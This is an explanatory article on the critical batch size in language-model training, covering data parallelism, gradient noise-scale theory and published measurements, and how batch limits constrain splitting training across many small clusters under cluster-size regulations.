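# Critical batch size as a limit on splitting AI training across many small clusters

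## How a training run is divided among clusters

A language model learns through many small updates, each based on a batch of text. The critical batch size is the size beyond which a larger batch no longer reduces the number of updates proportionally. This limits how much time a developer can save by splitting a training run across many small clusters, which are groups of chips that share a fast network. Doubling the number of clusters roughly halves the training time when there are few of them, but later doublings save less, and eventually almost nothing.

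Cluster size matters to regulators because a rule that requires registration or monitoring only for clusters above a stated size does not cover smaller ones. If enough small clusters could train a model as quickly as one large cluster, a developer could use them to avoid the rule with little disadvantage.

### Tokens, gradients and batches

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token of English and puts Dante's *Divine Comedy* at about 125,000 tokens.

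The model is a large set of numbers called parameters. During training it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss measures how badly those probabilities matched the token that came next. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The optimizer is a fixed rule that uses the gradient to shift every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each such update is called an optimizer step.

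The gradient from a single sentence is unreliable because one sentence is a tiny and unrepresentative sample of language. Developers therefore average the gradient over a batch of many passages before each step. The batch size, B, is the total number of tokens in the batch across all clusters. Avesani and colleagues give one to ten million tokens as the usual range. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used a batch of about 3.2 million. B can also change during a run. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a run in which B grew from about 1 million to about 25 million tokens, in seven stages over roughly 2 trillion tokens.

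### One step on many replicas

Data parallelism is the usual way to divide a batch among clusters. Each cluster holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own part of the batch. If each of K clusters processes b tokens per step, the total batch size is B = K × b tokens.

Each cluster has to hold a whole replica of the model. Avesani and colleagues estimate that the parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model take up 200 gigabytes, and that everything training keeps in memory often takes four to ten times as much. That would require 10 to 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so memory alone allows quite small clusters, even for a large model.

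Avesani and colleagues also work through a single step on eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). Their model is small enough for each GPU to hold a replica of its own, and the batch is 524,288 tokens. The step goes like this:

1. All eight replicas start with identical parameters, and each receives a different 65,536 tokens.
2. Each GPU computes the gradient for its share. Its memory has room for only half the share at a time, so it works through two halves and adds up the results.
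3. The GPUs exchange their gradients in an operation named all-reduce, which combines all eight and returns the result to every GPU. This exchange is the synchronization.
4. Each GPU applies the same update, which leaves the replicas identical again and ready for the next step.

Splitting a batch among clusters does not change the update. The gradient of a batch is an average, so when the shares are equal, averaging the clusters' gradients gives the gradient of the whole batch. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) checks this on a toy model with four shares. Eight clusters with 65,536 tokens each therefore produce the same model as one cluster with 524,288, apart from rounding. The critical batch size limits the size of the batch directly and the number of clusters only indirectly, so it also applies to a single very large data center.

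*Agora* (2026) describes this kind of training as a sequence of global barriers, at each of which all replicas hold the same parameters, exchange gradients and apply the same update. Each replica must wait for the exchange to finish before starting the next step, because the next gradient depends on the updated parameters. For the same reason, two steps of one run cannot happen at the same time, however much hardware is available.

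Meta already trains across buildings in this way. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a system with 10 to 20 replicas of thousands of GPUs each. Meta keeps each replica inside one building, or one zone of a building, and spreads the replicas over several buildings. Messages between buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack, but the exchange of gradients between replicas tolerates that delay better than the constant traffic inside a replica does. A normal step takes about 20 seconds. When one replica fails, the others carry on with a smaller batch, and in tests on 256 GPUs this had no significant effect on the final model. Separate buildings can therefore share a run step by step, but this is limited evidence about small clusters, because the buildings are close together, Meta built a dedicated network between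 them, and each replica is a very large machine.

### Compute, steps and time

The computing work in a run depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the approximation that is still in general use:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the gradient takes about four more. The rule leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which is a small part of the total unless the passages are very long compared with the width of the model.

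For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, N is the number of active parameters, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models that each processed about 10.5 trillion tokens. By the rule, the ordinary model, with 8 billion parameters, took about 5 × 10²³ operations. The mixture-of-experts model took about 2 × 10²³, because only about 3 billion of its 32 billion parameters are active.

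The length of a run is the number of optimizer steps, S, multiplied by the time per step. Since the total number of training tokens, D, equals the batch size, B, times S, a run can process the same text in many steps with small batches or in fewer steps with large ones. In the first phase of the LLM-jp-4 runs, one model processed 6.3 trillion tokens in 3,000,000 steps of 512 passages each, and the other processed the same number in 1,500,000 steps of 1,024 passages each. The two models differ in design, so comparing them doesn't show whether either would have reached the same loss with batches twice as large and half as many steps.

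At Meta's 20 seconds per step, a training run can complete about 390,000 steps in 90 days. A developer whose run would take more steps, or who wants to finish sooner, has to reduce the number of steps or shorten each one.

### Two ways to add clusters

Suppose a run uses eight clusters and the developer adds eight more, each processing as many tokens per step as the old ones. The batch doubles, and a step takes about as long as before. If each token remains as useful as it was, the run needs half as many steps, so it finishes in about half the time with the same total computation.

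A larger batch helps only because it gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) note in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that at some size the estimate is precise enough that more precision is of no use. Past this critical batch size, extra clusters still process tokens at full speed, but those tokens save fewer and fewer training steps.

The developer can also keep the batch size the same and divide the batch among sixteen clusters instead of eight, so that each cluster does half as much work per step. The number of steps and the resulting model do not change, so the critical batch size does not limit this approach. The limit is instead the shortest step that a cluster and its network can complete.

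The small model of Avesani and colleagues is enough to show this limit in numbers. One of their GPUs gets through about 105,000 tokens per second when it has 32 passages to work on, but only about 65,000 when it has a single one, because a nearly empty chip is an inefficient chip. The gradient of the model takes up 256 megabytes, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that combining gradients obliges each participant to receive almost twice that amount when the participants are many. Assume a link of 10 gigabits per second for each GPU, and an exchange that starts only when the computing is done. With the batch fixed at 524,288 tokens, one step then takes:

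| GPUs | Tokens per GPU | Computing | Exchange | Whole step | Speed-up over one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | 5.0 s | none | 5.0 s | 1 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.62 s | 0.36 s | 0.98 s | 5 |
| 16 | 32,768 | 0.31 s | 0.38 s | 0.70 s | 7 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 0.02 s | 0.41 s | 0.42 s | 12 |

Going from 16 GPUs to 512 multiplies the hardware by 32 but less than doubles the speed. Each GPU spends less time computing because it has less text to process, but the gradient it must exchange is still as large as the model. Practical systems, including Meta's, hide part of the exchange by starting it while the GPUs are still computing. In this example, that would help at 8 GPUs, but with 16 or more the step would still take about 0.4 seconds.

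A faster link would lower that floor, up to a point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph distinguish bandwidth, the amount of data a network carries per second, from latency, the delay before even the smallest message arrives. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, adding chips leaves each one idle for more of the time but still increases the cluster's total output, whereas adding chips brings no benefit when latency is the bottleneck. A training step has to pass through the model's layers one after another, so the delays add up. Inside a data center, a message on a specialized network takes about a microsecond, and the quickest matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100 chip takes 4.5 microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph judged these delays too small to matter for the training runs of 2024. Messages between distant clusters take far longer, which is one reason to keep each replica within one site.

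A developer can combine the two approaches by using the largest useful batch and the smallest local shares the network allows. The shortest possible training time is then the minimum number of steps needed to reach the target loss, multiplied by the shortest step time the hardware allows.

### The three regimes

The classic measurements of how larger batches reduce the number of training steps come from Shallue, Lee and colleagues at Google, in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2019). They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of model, data set and training algorithm. For each workload, they picked a target error and counted the steps needed to reach it at different batch sizes. They retuned the learning rate (the size of each shift in the parameters) and other settings for every batch size. Earlier studies had often tuned the settings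 for one batch size and used a rule of thumb to set them for the others, which favors the batch size that was tuned.

All the workloads followed the same pattern. At small batch sizes, doubling the batch halved the number of steps. At larger sizes, doubling the batch still reduced the number of steps, but by less than half. Eventually, increasing the batch size did not reduce the number of steps at all.

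Suppose a hypothetical run reaches its target in 100,000 steps with a batch of one million tokens, and the developer doubles the batch by doubling the number of clusters. In the regime of proportional savings, the run now needs 50,000 steps and the same 100 billion tokens. Under diminishing returns, it might need 70,000 steps, so the developer uses 40% more computing to finish 30% sooner. In the last regime, the run still takes 100,000 steps, so the added clusters contribute nothing.

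The batch sizes at which one regime gave way to the next varied widely. Proportional savings ended at between 16 and 8,192 examples (images or sentences), and the largest useful batch was between roughly 500 and 65,000. The training algorithm accounted for part of the spread. On one small image task, proportional savings ended at 16 examples with the plainest algorithm and at 256 with a variant that carries some of each update over into the next. Most of the models tested were small image classifiers of their day, so these figures are not a sound basis for calculating how many clusters could train a modern language model. The shape of the curve has held up better. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes speed as growing almost linearly with the number of devices up to the critical batch size and less than linearly beyond it.

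According to the survey, still larger batches may harm training. Shallue and colleagues never saw a larger batch increase the number of steps needed, and they traced many reports of harm to how the runs were compared. If two runs get the same amount of data, the one with the larger batch takes fewer steps. When a larger batch doesn't reduce the steps needed proportionally, this difference alone makes that run's result worse.

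A larger batch appears to do harm in at least one setting. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) covers developers who have little text and train on it many times, whereas most language models are trained on their text about once. With 1.5 billion parameters and a pool of 1 billion tokens, a smaller batch on fewer GPUs could reach a lower loss than a larger batch on more GPUs, even when time was short. A developer in that position who doubled the number of clusters, and the batch with it, could end up with a worse model.

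## Why larger batches give diminishing returns

A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but even a perfect gradient lowers the loss by only a limited amount per step. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) used these two facts in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* to derive a formula for the number of steps and the amount of data a run needs at each batch size. Their derivation starts with a single step and then adds up the steps of a whole run.

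### Signal and noise in a batch gradient

Suppose a developer computed the gradient separately for every token in the training data. The average of all these gradients is the true gradient, G. A batch of B randomly chosen tokens gives an estimate of it, G_est, with two properties:

average of G_est = G

variance of G_est = Σ / B

Here Σ (capital sigma) is the covariance matrix of the single-token gradients, a table with one row and one column for every parameter. Its diagonal holds the variance of each parameter's gradient from one token to the next, and the other entries show how two parameters' gradients vary together. Σ is divided by B because averaging B independent samples divides the variance by B. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving the error takes four times as many tokens.

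Batch size can reasonably be measured in tokens, even though neighboring tokens in a passage are not independent. When McCandlish and colleagues varied the number and length of the passages in a batch, the results depended mainly on the total number of tokens.

Suppose a model has a single parameter with a true gradient of 1, and single-token gradients scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 1,000. With a batch of 10,000 tokens, the typical error is 10, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the update goes in the right direction only 54% of the time. With a million tokens, the typical error is 1 and the direction is right 84% of the time. With 100 million tokens, the typical error is 0.1 and the direction is practically always right. Another hundredfold increase would reduce the error to 0.01, which would hardly change the step.

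Very noisy steps still make progress because their errors partly cancel over time. In this example, ten steps with batches of 10,000 tokens achieve about as much as one longer step with a batch of 100,000. Ten clusters can therefore process the ten small batches in parallel with almost no loss of progress.

### How far one step can lower the loss

Write θ (theta) for the list of all parameters, L(θ) for the loss, and ε (epsilon) for the learning rate. If the parameters move a short way in the direction −V, the new loss is approximately

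L(θ − εV) ≈ L(θ) − ε GᵀV + ½ ε² VᵀHV

GᵀV multiplies G and V entry by entry and adds the products, which gives the slope of the loss along V. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives describing how the gradient changes as the parameters move. VᵀHV is therefore the curvature of the loss along V. Curvature matters because the loss falls more slowly near the bottom of a valley and then rises, so too long a step ends up on the opposite side, possibly higher than it started.

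With a perfect gradient, V equals G, and the loss falls by ε|G|² − ½ε²GᵀHG, where |G|² is the sum of the squared entries of G. The gain grows in proportion to ε while the penalty grows with its square, so there is a best step size and a largest possible reduction:

ε_max = |G|² / GᵀHG

ΔL_max = ½ |G|⁴ / GᵀHG

One step along the gradient can reduce the loss by at most ΔL_max, however much data is used to estimate the gradient. At that point the curvature of the loss limits progress, and adding clusters doesn't change the curvature.

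With a real batch, V is the noisy estimate G_est. The noise leaves the gain unchanged on average, since its errors are as often positive as negative. It does increase the penalty, because the penalty depends on the square of the step and squared errors don't cancel. The average reduction in loss becomes

ε|G|² − ½ ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a table's diagonal entries, and tr(HΣ) is the total noise variance weighted by curvature. Noise in a steep direction costs more than the same noise in a flat one. Choosing the best ε for this expression gives

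ε_opt = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

ΔL_opt = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

B_noise is the gradient noise scale. With a batch size of one-tenth of B_noise, a step achieves 9% of the largest possible reduction in loss. This rises to 50% at B_noise, 91% at ten times B_noise, and 99% at a hundred times B_noise. The first tenfold increase in batch size therefore multiplies the progress per step by 5.5, the second by 1.8, and the third by less than 1.1.

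The best step size, ε_opt, follows the same formula as the progress. A developer with a small batch has to take short steps, because any step longer than 2ε_opt raises the loss on average. A larger batch speeds up training by allowing longer steps, until curvature rather than noise limits the step size.

### A noise scale that developers can measure

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, so computing B_noise directly is impractical. McCandlish and colleagues therefore made a further assumption, which they themselves described as unrealistic: that the loss curves equally in every direction. H is then a multiple of the identity matrix, the curvature cancels out, and the noise scale simplifies to

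B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

B_simple is the total variance of the single-token gradients divided by |G|², the squared size of the true gradient. In the one-parameter example, it is 1,000² / 1², or a million tokens. For a batch of B tokens, the expected squared error of the gradient is B_simple/B times |G|², so noise and signal are equally strong when B equals B_simple.

Training on several replicas provides the measurements with almost no extra work. The squared length of a batch gradient is on average |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, which is larger for small batches because their gradients are noisier. Measuring it for both the replicas' local gradients and the combined gradient gives two equations that can be solved for |G|² and tr(Σ).

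Suppose eight replicas process 65,536 tokens each. The local gradients have an average squared size of 9, in arbitrary units, and the combined gradient has a squared size of 2. This gives |G|² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 524,288, so the noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², is 524,288 tokens, the size of the whole batch. Single measurements fluctuate a lot, so developers average each quantity over many steps before dividing.

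### From one step to a whole run

The formula for ΔL_opt implies that a run with batch size B needs 1 + B_noise/B steps to make the progress of one step with a perfect gradient. Each of those steps uses B tokens, so the same progress takes B + B_noise tokens.

Adding this up over the run gives the total steps, S, and the total data, E, needed to reach a chosen loss. S_min is the number of steps with perfect gradients, and E_min is the data needed with tiny batches. The noise scale changes during training, so the critical batch size, B_crit, is its average over the S_min perfect steps:

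S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min (1 + B/B_crit)

B_crit = E_min / S_min

Eliminating B from the first two lines leaves a single curve that relates steps to data:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

Researchers can find B_crit without measuring noise by training to the same loss at several batch sizes, recording S and E for each, and fitting the curve. *Power Lines*, a 2025 paper on language models, still defines B_crit by such a fit.

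The table applies the formulas to a hypothetical run with S_min = 50,000 steps and B_crit = 2 million tokens, which makes E_min 100 billion tokens.

| Batch size | Steps | Data | Steps in the example | Tokens in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B_crit / 5 (0.4 million) | 6 × S_min | 1.2 × E_min | 300,000 | 120 billion |
| B_crit (2 million) | 2 × S_min | 2 × E_min | 100,000 | 200 billion |
| 5 × B_crit (10 million) | 1.2 × S_min | 6 × E_min | 60,000 | 600 billion |

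If each cluster's share of the batch stays the same, each row of the table uses five times as many clusters as the row above. The first fivefold increase cuts the number of steps to a third but requires two-thirds more data. The second cuts the steps by only 40% and triples the data. After that, even an unlimited number of clusters could remove only a sixth of the remaining steps. Computation rises in proportion to data, so the fastest run in the table uses five times as much computation as the slowest.

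A run at B_crit needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data, which makes B_crit a natural compromise between the two. Batches larger than B_crit still reduce the number of steps, and the three regimes that Shallue and colleagues observed are parts of one smooth curve in this model. A developer who cares much more about time than money may reasonably go well past B_crit.

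Some researchers use a stricter definition of the critical batch size, B_20, which is the batch size in the first row, where a run needs 20% more data than at small batches. On this curve B_20 is one fifth of B_crit, so two papers can report values five times apart for the same run only because they use different definitions.

### The 2018 experiments

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on image classification, image generation, language modeling and game playing. For each task, they trained at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each. They then set several performance targets, recorded the fastest run to reach each target at each batch size, and fitted the curve to get B_crit. Separately, they measured B_simple during a single well-tuned run.

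The curve fitted most tasks well. Some of the Atari video games departed from it at very small batches, possibly because other settings matter more there. The prediction from the noise scale was rougher:

| Task | B_crit early in the run | B_crit for the run | B_simple, average | B_simple ÷ B_crit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 20 | 200 | 900 | 4.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 50 | 500 | 4,000 | 8 |
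| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 300 | 900 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | 1,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 2 |
| Autoencoder (reconstructs house numbers) | 10 | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Variational autoencoder (same images) | 10 | 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Billion Word (language model) | 700 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Atari, seven games | 100–1,000 | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 | about 2.5 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 300,000 | 0.1 |
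| Dota 2, five against five | not measured | over 8,000,000 | 24,000,000 | unknown |

The units are images for the image models, tokens for the language model, and frames for the games. McCandlish and colleagues label the run-level critical batch sizes as averages in one place and as end-of-run values in another, so the ratios are approximate. They lacked the resources for the full set of runs on the larger Dota game, so they estimated the figure of 8 million from the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team was already using.

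The useful batch ranged from a few dozen images to millions of game frames across tasks, and the noise scale followed most of that variation. McCandlish and colleagues claimed accuracy to within about an order of magnitude. That is fair for most of the table but somewhat overstates the accuracy for the two autoencoders, where the noise scale was 20 times too low. It was also ten times too low for the smaller Dota game, so a developer who relied on it there would have used a tenth of the clusters that could have helped. The noise scale was too high for every image classifier and too low for both image generators. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in 433 newer runs, with the noise scale also too low for language models.

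The language model in the 2018 tests was a good match, but it was a single-layer LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on sequences of 20 tokens. Its critical batch size of 100,000 tokens is far smaller than the batches developers now use, and is weak evidence of the limit for a large modern model.

### Why the limit rises during training

In every task where both were measured, the critical batch size was higher over the whole run than at the start. For the language model, it was 700 tokens at the start and 100,000 over the whole run. For the smaller Dota game, the figures were 50,000 and 3 million frames.

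The formula for B_simple explains the rise. As the loss approaches a minimum, the true gradient shrinks while the variation between examples stays roughly the same, so the ratio of noise to signal grows. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), a summary of the research for general readers, illustrates this with an image classifier. The classifier first learns edges and textures, which appear in nearly every picture, so a few pictures are enough to work out what to change. Later it learns to tell whole objects apart, and many pictures in a large batch each contribute something different.

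Model size had little direct effect on the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues compared LSTMs of three sizes and found about the same noise scale at the same loss. The larger models ended with a higher noise scale because they reached a lower loss. Harder tasks also seemed to have higher noise scales, judging by the two versions of Dota.

If the limit rises during a run, a fixed batch is too large at the start and too small at the end. In McCandlish and colleagues' theory, the most efficient schedule increases the batch in proportion to the square root of the noise scale. Given the growth in noise scale they measured for the house-number classifier, the theory predicted that this schedule would cut the steps above S_min by only 4% for the same total data. In tests the benefit was sometimes larger, and varying the batch seemed to lower S_min itself, which the theory doesn't explain. The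 learning rate changed along with the batch in those tests, so the varying batch may not account for all of the benefit.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the developer chooses the best learning rate for each batch size. With a fixed learning rate ε, and a curvature of 1 in all directions, the average loss keeps falling only while B is larger than ½ε × B_noise. Since the noise scale rises during training, training with a small batch can work well at first and later stall. The smallest batch is then no longer the one that needs the least data to reach a given loss.

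In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters. Larger batches needed more data to reach high losses, as the 2018 curve predicts, but less data to reach low losses. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the critical batch size no longer holds for training with a constant learning rate, which is now common for most of a run. However, they used the same learning rate for every batch size, from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. Their result is good evidence of what happens without retuning, but it is only weak evidence against the theory, which requires the learning rate to be retuned for each batch size.

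A badly chosen learning rate also distorts the noise scale. When McCandlish and colleagues temporarily reduced the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the measured noise scale was 16 times higher until they restored the ratio. With a lower learning rate, the parameters settle closer to the local minimum, where the gradient is small compared with the noise. Someone who measured the noise scale in such a run would greatly overestimate how many clusters could be useful.

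The theory also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, in which each update is the batch gradient multiplied by the learning rate. Developers mostly train language models with other optimizers, such as Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients usually are. As *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) explains, this estimate includes noise that shrinks as batches grow, and averaging over time doesn't remove the dependence on batch size. Adam therefore automatically takes shorter steps when batches are small. In the 2018 experiments, Adam's best learning rate rose more slowly with batch size than the theory predicts for plain gradient descent, though the predicted curve of steps against data still fitted the results.

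Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that it is unclear whether the noise scale is a valid stand-in for the critical batch size when training with Adam. In *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*, Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026) derived a different noise scale for a simpler relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. For this method, the error term falls as 1/√B instead of 1/B. At a batch size 100 times the new noise scale, the progress per step guaranteed by their formula is 81% of its maximum, whereas plain gradient descent reaches 99% at 100 times its own noise scale. The formula gives a lower bound, so actual progress may be better. If progress does follow the formula, returns diminish more gradually than on the 2018 curve, and adding clusters remains somewhat useful for longer.

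The quadratic approximation of the loss holds only close to the current parameters. If the terms it leaves out are large, each step can make more or less progress than the formula predicts. McCandlish and colleagues expected this to be a minor problem because individual updates are small. They were more concerned that the theory is based on the best next step, which isn't always best for the whole run. Training that always took the locally best step along a nearly exact gradient worked badly in practice. The first few steps lowered the loss a great deal, and the rest lowered it little.

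Successful runs tended to settle into steps about twice as long as the locally best one. On a quadratic loss, a step of that length gains nothing because it overshoots the minimum and ends at the same loss on the other side. The parameters probably bounce back and forth in the steep directions while making slow progress in the flat ones. If so, ΔL_opt is a poor estimate of actual progress per step, but the curve's good fit suggests that the formula still gets the relative speeds of different batch sizes about right. If some noise helps training, however, the true critical batch size is lower than the theory predicts.

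Equal curvature in all directions is the assumption behind B_simple alone, and it can fail badly. Consider two parameters, one with a curvature of 100 and the other with a curvature of 1. Let the noise variance be 10,000 in the steep direction and 100 in the flat one. This proportion is realistic in at least one setting: *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) derives noise that grows with curvature for a simplified regression model. The two noise scales then depend on where the true gradient points:

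| True gradient (steep, flat) | B_simple | B_noise |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10,100 | about 10,000 |
| (1, 1) | 5,050 | about 9,900 |
| (0, 1) | 10,100 | about 1,000,000 |

When the gradient lies mostly in the flat direction, as it would late in a run, after training has descended the steep sides of the valley, B_simple is about 100 times too low. Other arrangements of noise can make it too high. McCandlish and colleagues usually found that the two versions differed only by a small constant factor, and on the house-number task the full version predicted the critical batch size better. Aach and colleagues suggest uneven curvature as one reason for the errors in their measurements. They note that it is a known problem in language modeling, where a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

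The theory also concerns the loss on training data, not on new data. When McCandlish and colleagues repeated their small image tasks with test data, the critical batch sizes generally changed little, apart from a small dip at the very end of training.

Even when the fit is good, the curve has a questionable feature at its small-batch end. Since E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit), the smallest possible batch always needs the least data. Schaipp (2026) points out in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that this conflicts with results for AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, where the best batch size grows with the amount of training data. He proposes a different formula, in which the loss is a sum of separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps:

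L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/B^β + c/S^γ

L₀, a, b, c and the three exponents are constants that he fitted to 246 training runs of language models. (The b here is not the local share.) In this formula, a batch can be too small to reach the target loss, however many steps the run takes.

Both formulas still imply that reaching a given loss takes a minimum number of steps, however large the batch. In Schaipp's formula, the batch-size term disappears as B grows, but the term for the number of steps remains. Under either formula, a developer who adds clusters by enlarging the batch can't reduce the number of steps below that minimum, although the predicted number can approach it at different rates under the two formulas.

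## Measuring the critical batch size of language models

For language models with about a billion parameters, published critical batch sizes range from about 1 million to 17 million tokens. A developer who took the lower figure as the limit would stop adding clusters far sooner than one who took the higher. Part of the difference arises because the models trained for different lengths of time. Most of the rest comes from how researchers define and measure the limit. Some train many complete runs to the same loss, some compare short runs that branch off from a longer one, and some estimate it from the gradient noise scale.

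### Training to a target loss

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. Each passage was 512 tokens long, and batches ranged from 64 to 16,384 passages, or about 33,000 to 8.4 million tokens.

To set a target loss for each model, they trained it with a batch size of 256 passages on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation, and recorded its loss on text it had not seen. For the largest model this took 187,500 steps and 24.6 billion tokens. They then counted the steps each other batch size needed to reach the same loss. Their critical batch size, B_20, is the one at which reaching the target takes 20% more data than it does in the small-batch regime.

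Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run to reduce the loss further, but this requires knowing in advance when the run will end. With this method, the length of the run isn't known beforehand. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the model's recent parameters, which removes much of the noise that a falling learning rate would remove. In their tests, this worked about as well as lowering the learning rate at the right time.

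Tuning matters a great deal because the result depends on a difference of only 20%. For every model and batch size, Zhang and colleagues retuned how far back the average reached and how quickly Adam's estimate of gradient size adapted. In one comparison with the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the best settings reached the target more than 5,000 steps before the second best. Adam's usual setting suits batches of millions of tokens and works poorly below about 262,000. Leaving it unchanged would handicap the small-batch runs and make the measured critical batch size too high.

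The researchers tuned the learning rate less thoroughly. The same value worked best at every batch size, but the values they tried were about a factor of three apart, and they tried the highest one only on a model with 151 million parameters. If the largest batches would have done better with a rate between those tested, the true critical batch size is higher than the one they measured.

### Converting between definitions

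Zhang and colleagues fitted their step counts with a curve of the same form as the 2018 one:

S = a + c/B

Here a is S_min and c is E_min, so B_crit is c/a and the data used is aB + c. If the small-batch baseline has a batch size of B₀, the batch that needs 20% more data than the baseline satisfies

a × B_20 + c = 1.2 × (a × B₀ + c)

B_20 = B_crit/5 + 1.2 × B₀

When B₀ is negligible, B_20 is one fifth of B_crit. For a different tolerated overhead x, written as a fraction, the same steps give a batch size of x × B_crit + (1 + x) × B₀.

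For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the fit gave a = 3,897 steps and c = 43.4 million passages, with a baseline of 256 passages. The following batch sizes all come from that one fit:

| Definition | Passages | Tokens | Steps to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more data than the baseline | 1,395 | 0.7 million | 35,000 |
| 20% more data than the baseline (B_20) | 2,533 | 1.3 million | 21,000 |
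| 50% more data than the baseline | 5,950 | 3.0 million | 11,200 |
| Twice the minimum data (B_crit) | 11,131 | 5.7 million | 7,800 |

If each cluster processed 131,072 tokens per step, B_20 would correspond to about 10 clusters and B_crit to about 43. Training on 43 clusters would take a little over a third as many steps as training on 10, but use about two thirds more data.

The ratio of B_crit to B_20 is 4.4 here, not 5, because the baseline contributes 307 of the 2,533 passages in B_20. The baseline matters more in other experiments. Aach and colleagues also used the 20% rule, with the smallest batch they had run as the baseline. That was 32,768 tokens for language models of up to 203 million parameters, and 262,144 tokens for their two largest, with 707 million and 1 billion parameters, because runs with smaller batches would have taken too long. The term 1.2 × B₀ is therefore about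 39,000 tokens for the smaller models and 315,000 for the larger ones, while the critical batch sizes they measured reached only about a million. Small differences between model sizes in their results are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

A small error in the baseline also changes B_20 a lot. The fitted curve predicts about 173,000 steps at a batch of 256 passages, 8% fewer than the 187,500 the 1.2-billion-parameter run took. If the 20% allowance is calculated from the actual step count instead, and the rest of the curve is right, B_20 rises from 1.3 million to 1.9 million tokens.

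B_crit depends on a, the minimum number of steps, but not on the baseline. The value of a is an extrapolation. Even at the largest batch size in the experiments, the curve predicts about 6,500 steps, well above the estimated minimum of 3,897. When Zhang and colleagues let the exponent of B vary instead of fixing it at 1, the minimum fell to 3,389. The critical batch sizes barely changed, but a developer's estimate of the shortest possible run would be 13% lower.

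Zhang and colleagues also published separate formulas for overheads of 10%, 20% and 50%. For a run of 24.6 billion tokens, all three formulas give about 2,600 passages, whereas their curve gives 1,395 for 10% and 5,950 for 50%. These results are hard to reconcile. The curve is the better basis for conversion because it comes directly from the step counts.

Two related quantities sometimes go by similar names. The optimal batch size gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data. The maximum stable batch size is the largest that can reach a given loss, however much extra data it takes. Aach and colleagues point out that the critical batch size generally lies between the two.

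### Branching short runs from a checkpoint

Training complete runs at every batch size is too expensive for large models. Merrill and colleagues, in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, used a cheaper method on OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, two models whose training data and checkpoints the Allen Institute for AI has released. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. They counted batches in documents of 4,096 tokens each and proceeded as follows:

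1. Start several branches from the same checkpoint. Each has a batch k times the base size of 1,024 documents and a learning rate √k times the base rate.
2. Train every branch on 2 billion tokens.
3. Compare the final training losses, after some smoothing. The critical batch size is the largest batch whose loss is no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

Eight branches from one checkpoint process 16 billion tokens, less than 3% of the 600 billion that Merrill and colleagues took as their training budget. The method also gives a separate critical batch size for each point in the run, whereas training to a target loss gives only one for the whole run.

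For both models, the critical batch size started near zero, grew quickly and then leveled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues write that the rapid growth happened in the first "50k tokens", but they almost certainly mean steps, because a single batch holds millions of tokens. For the 1B model, they put the critical batch size at 2,048 documents after 168 billion tokens and 4,096 after 503 billion, and they used these values to plan a run with a growing batch.

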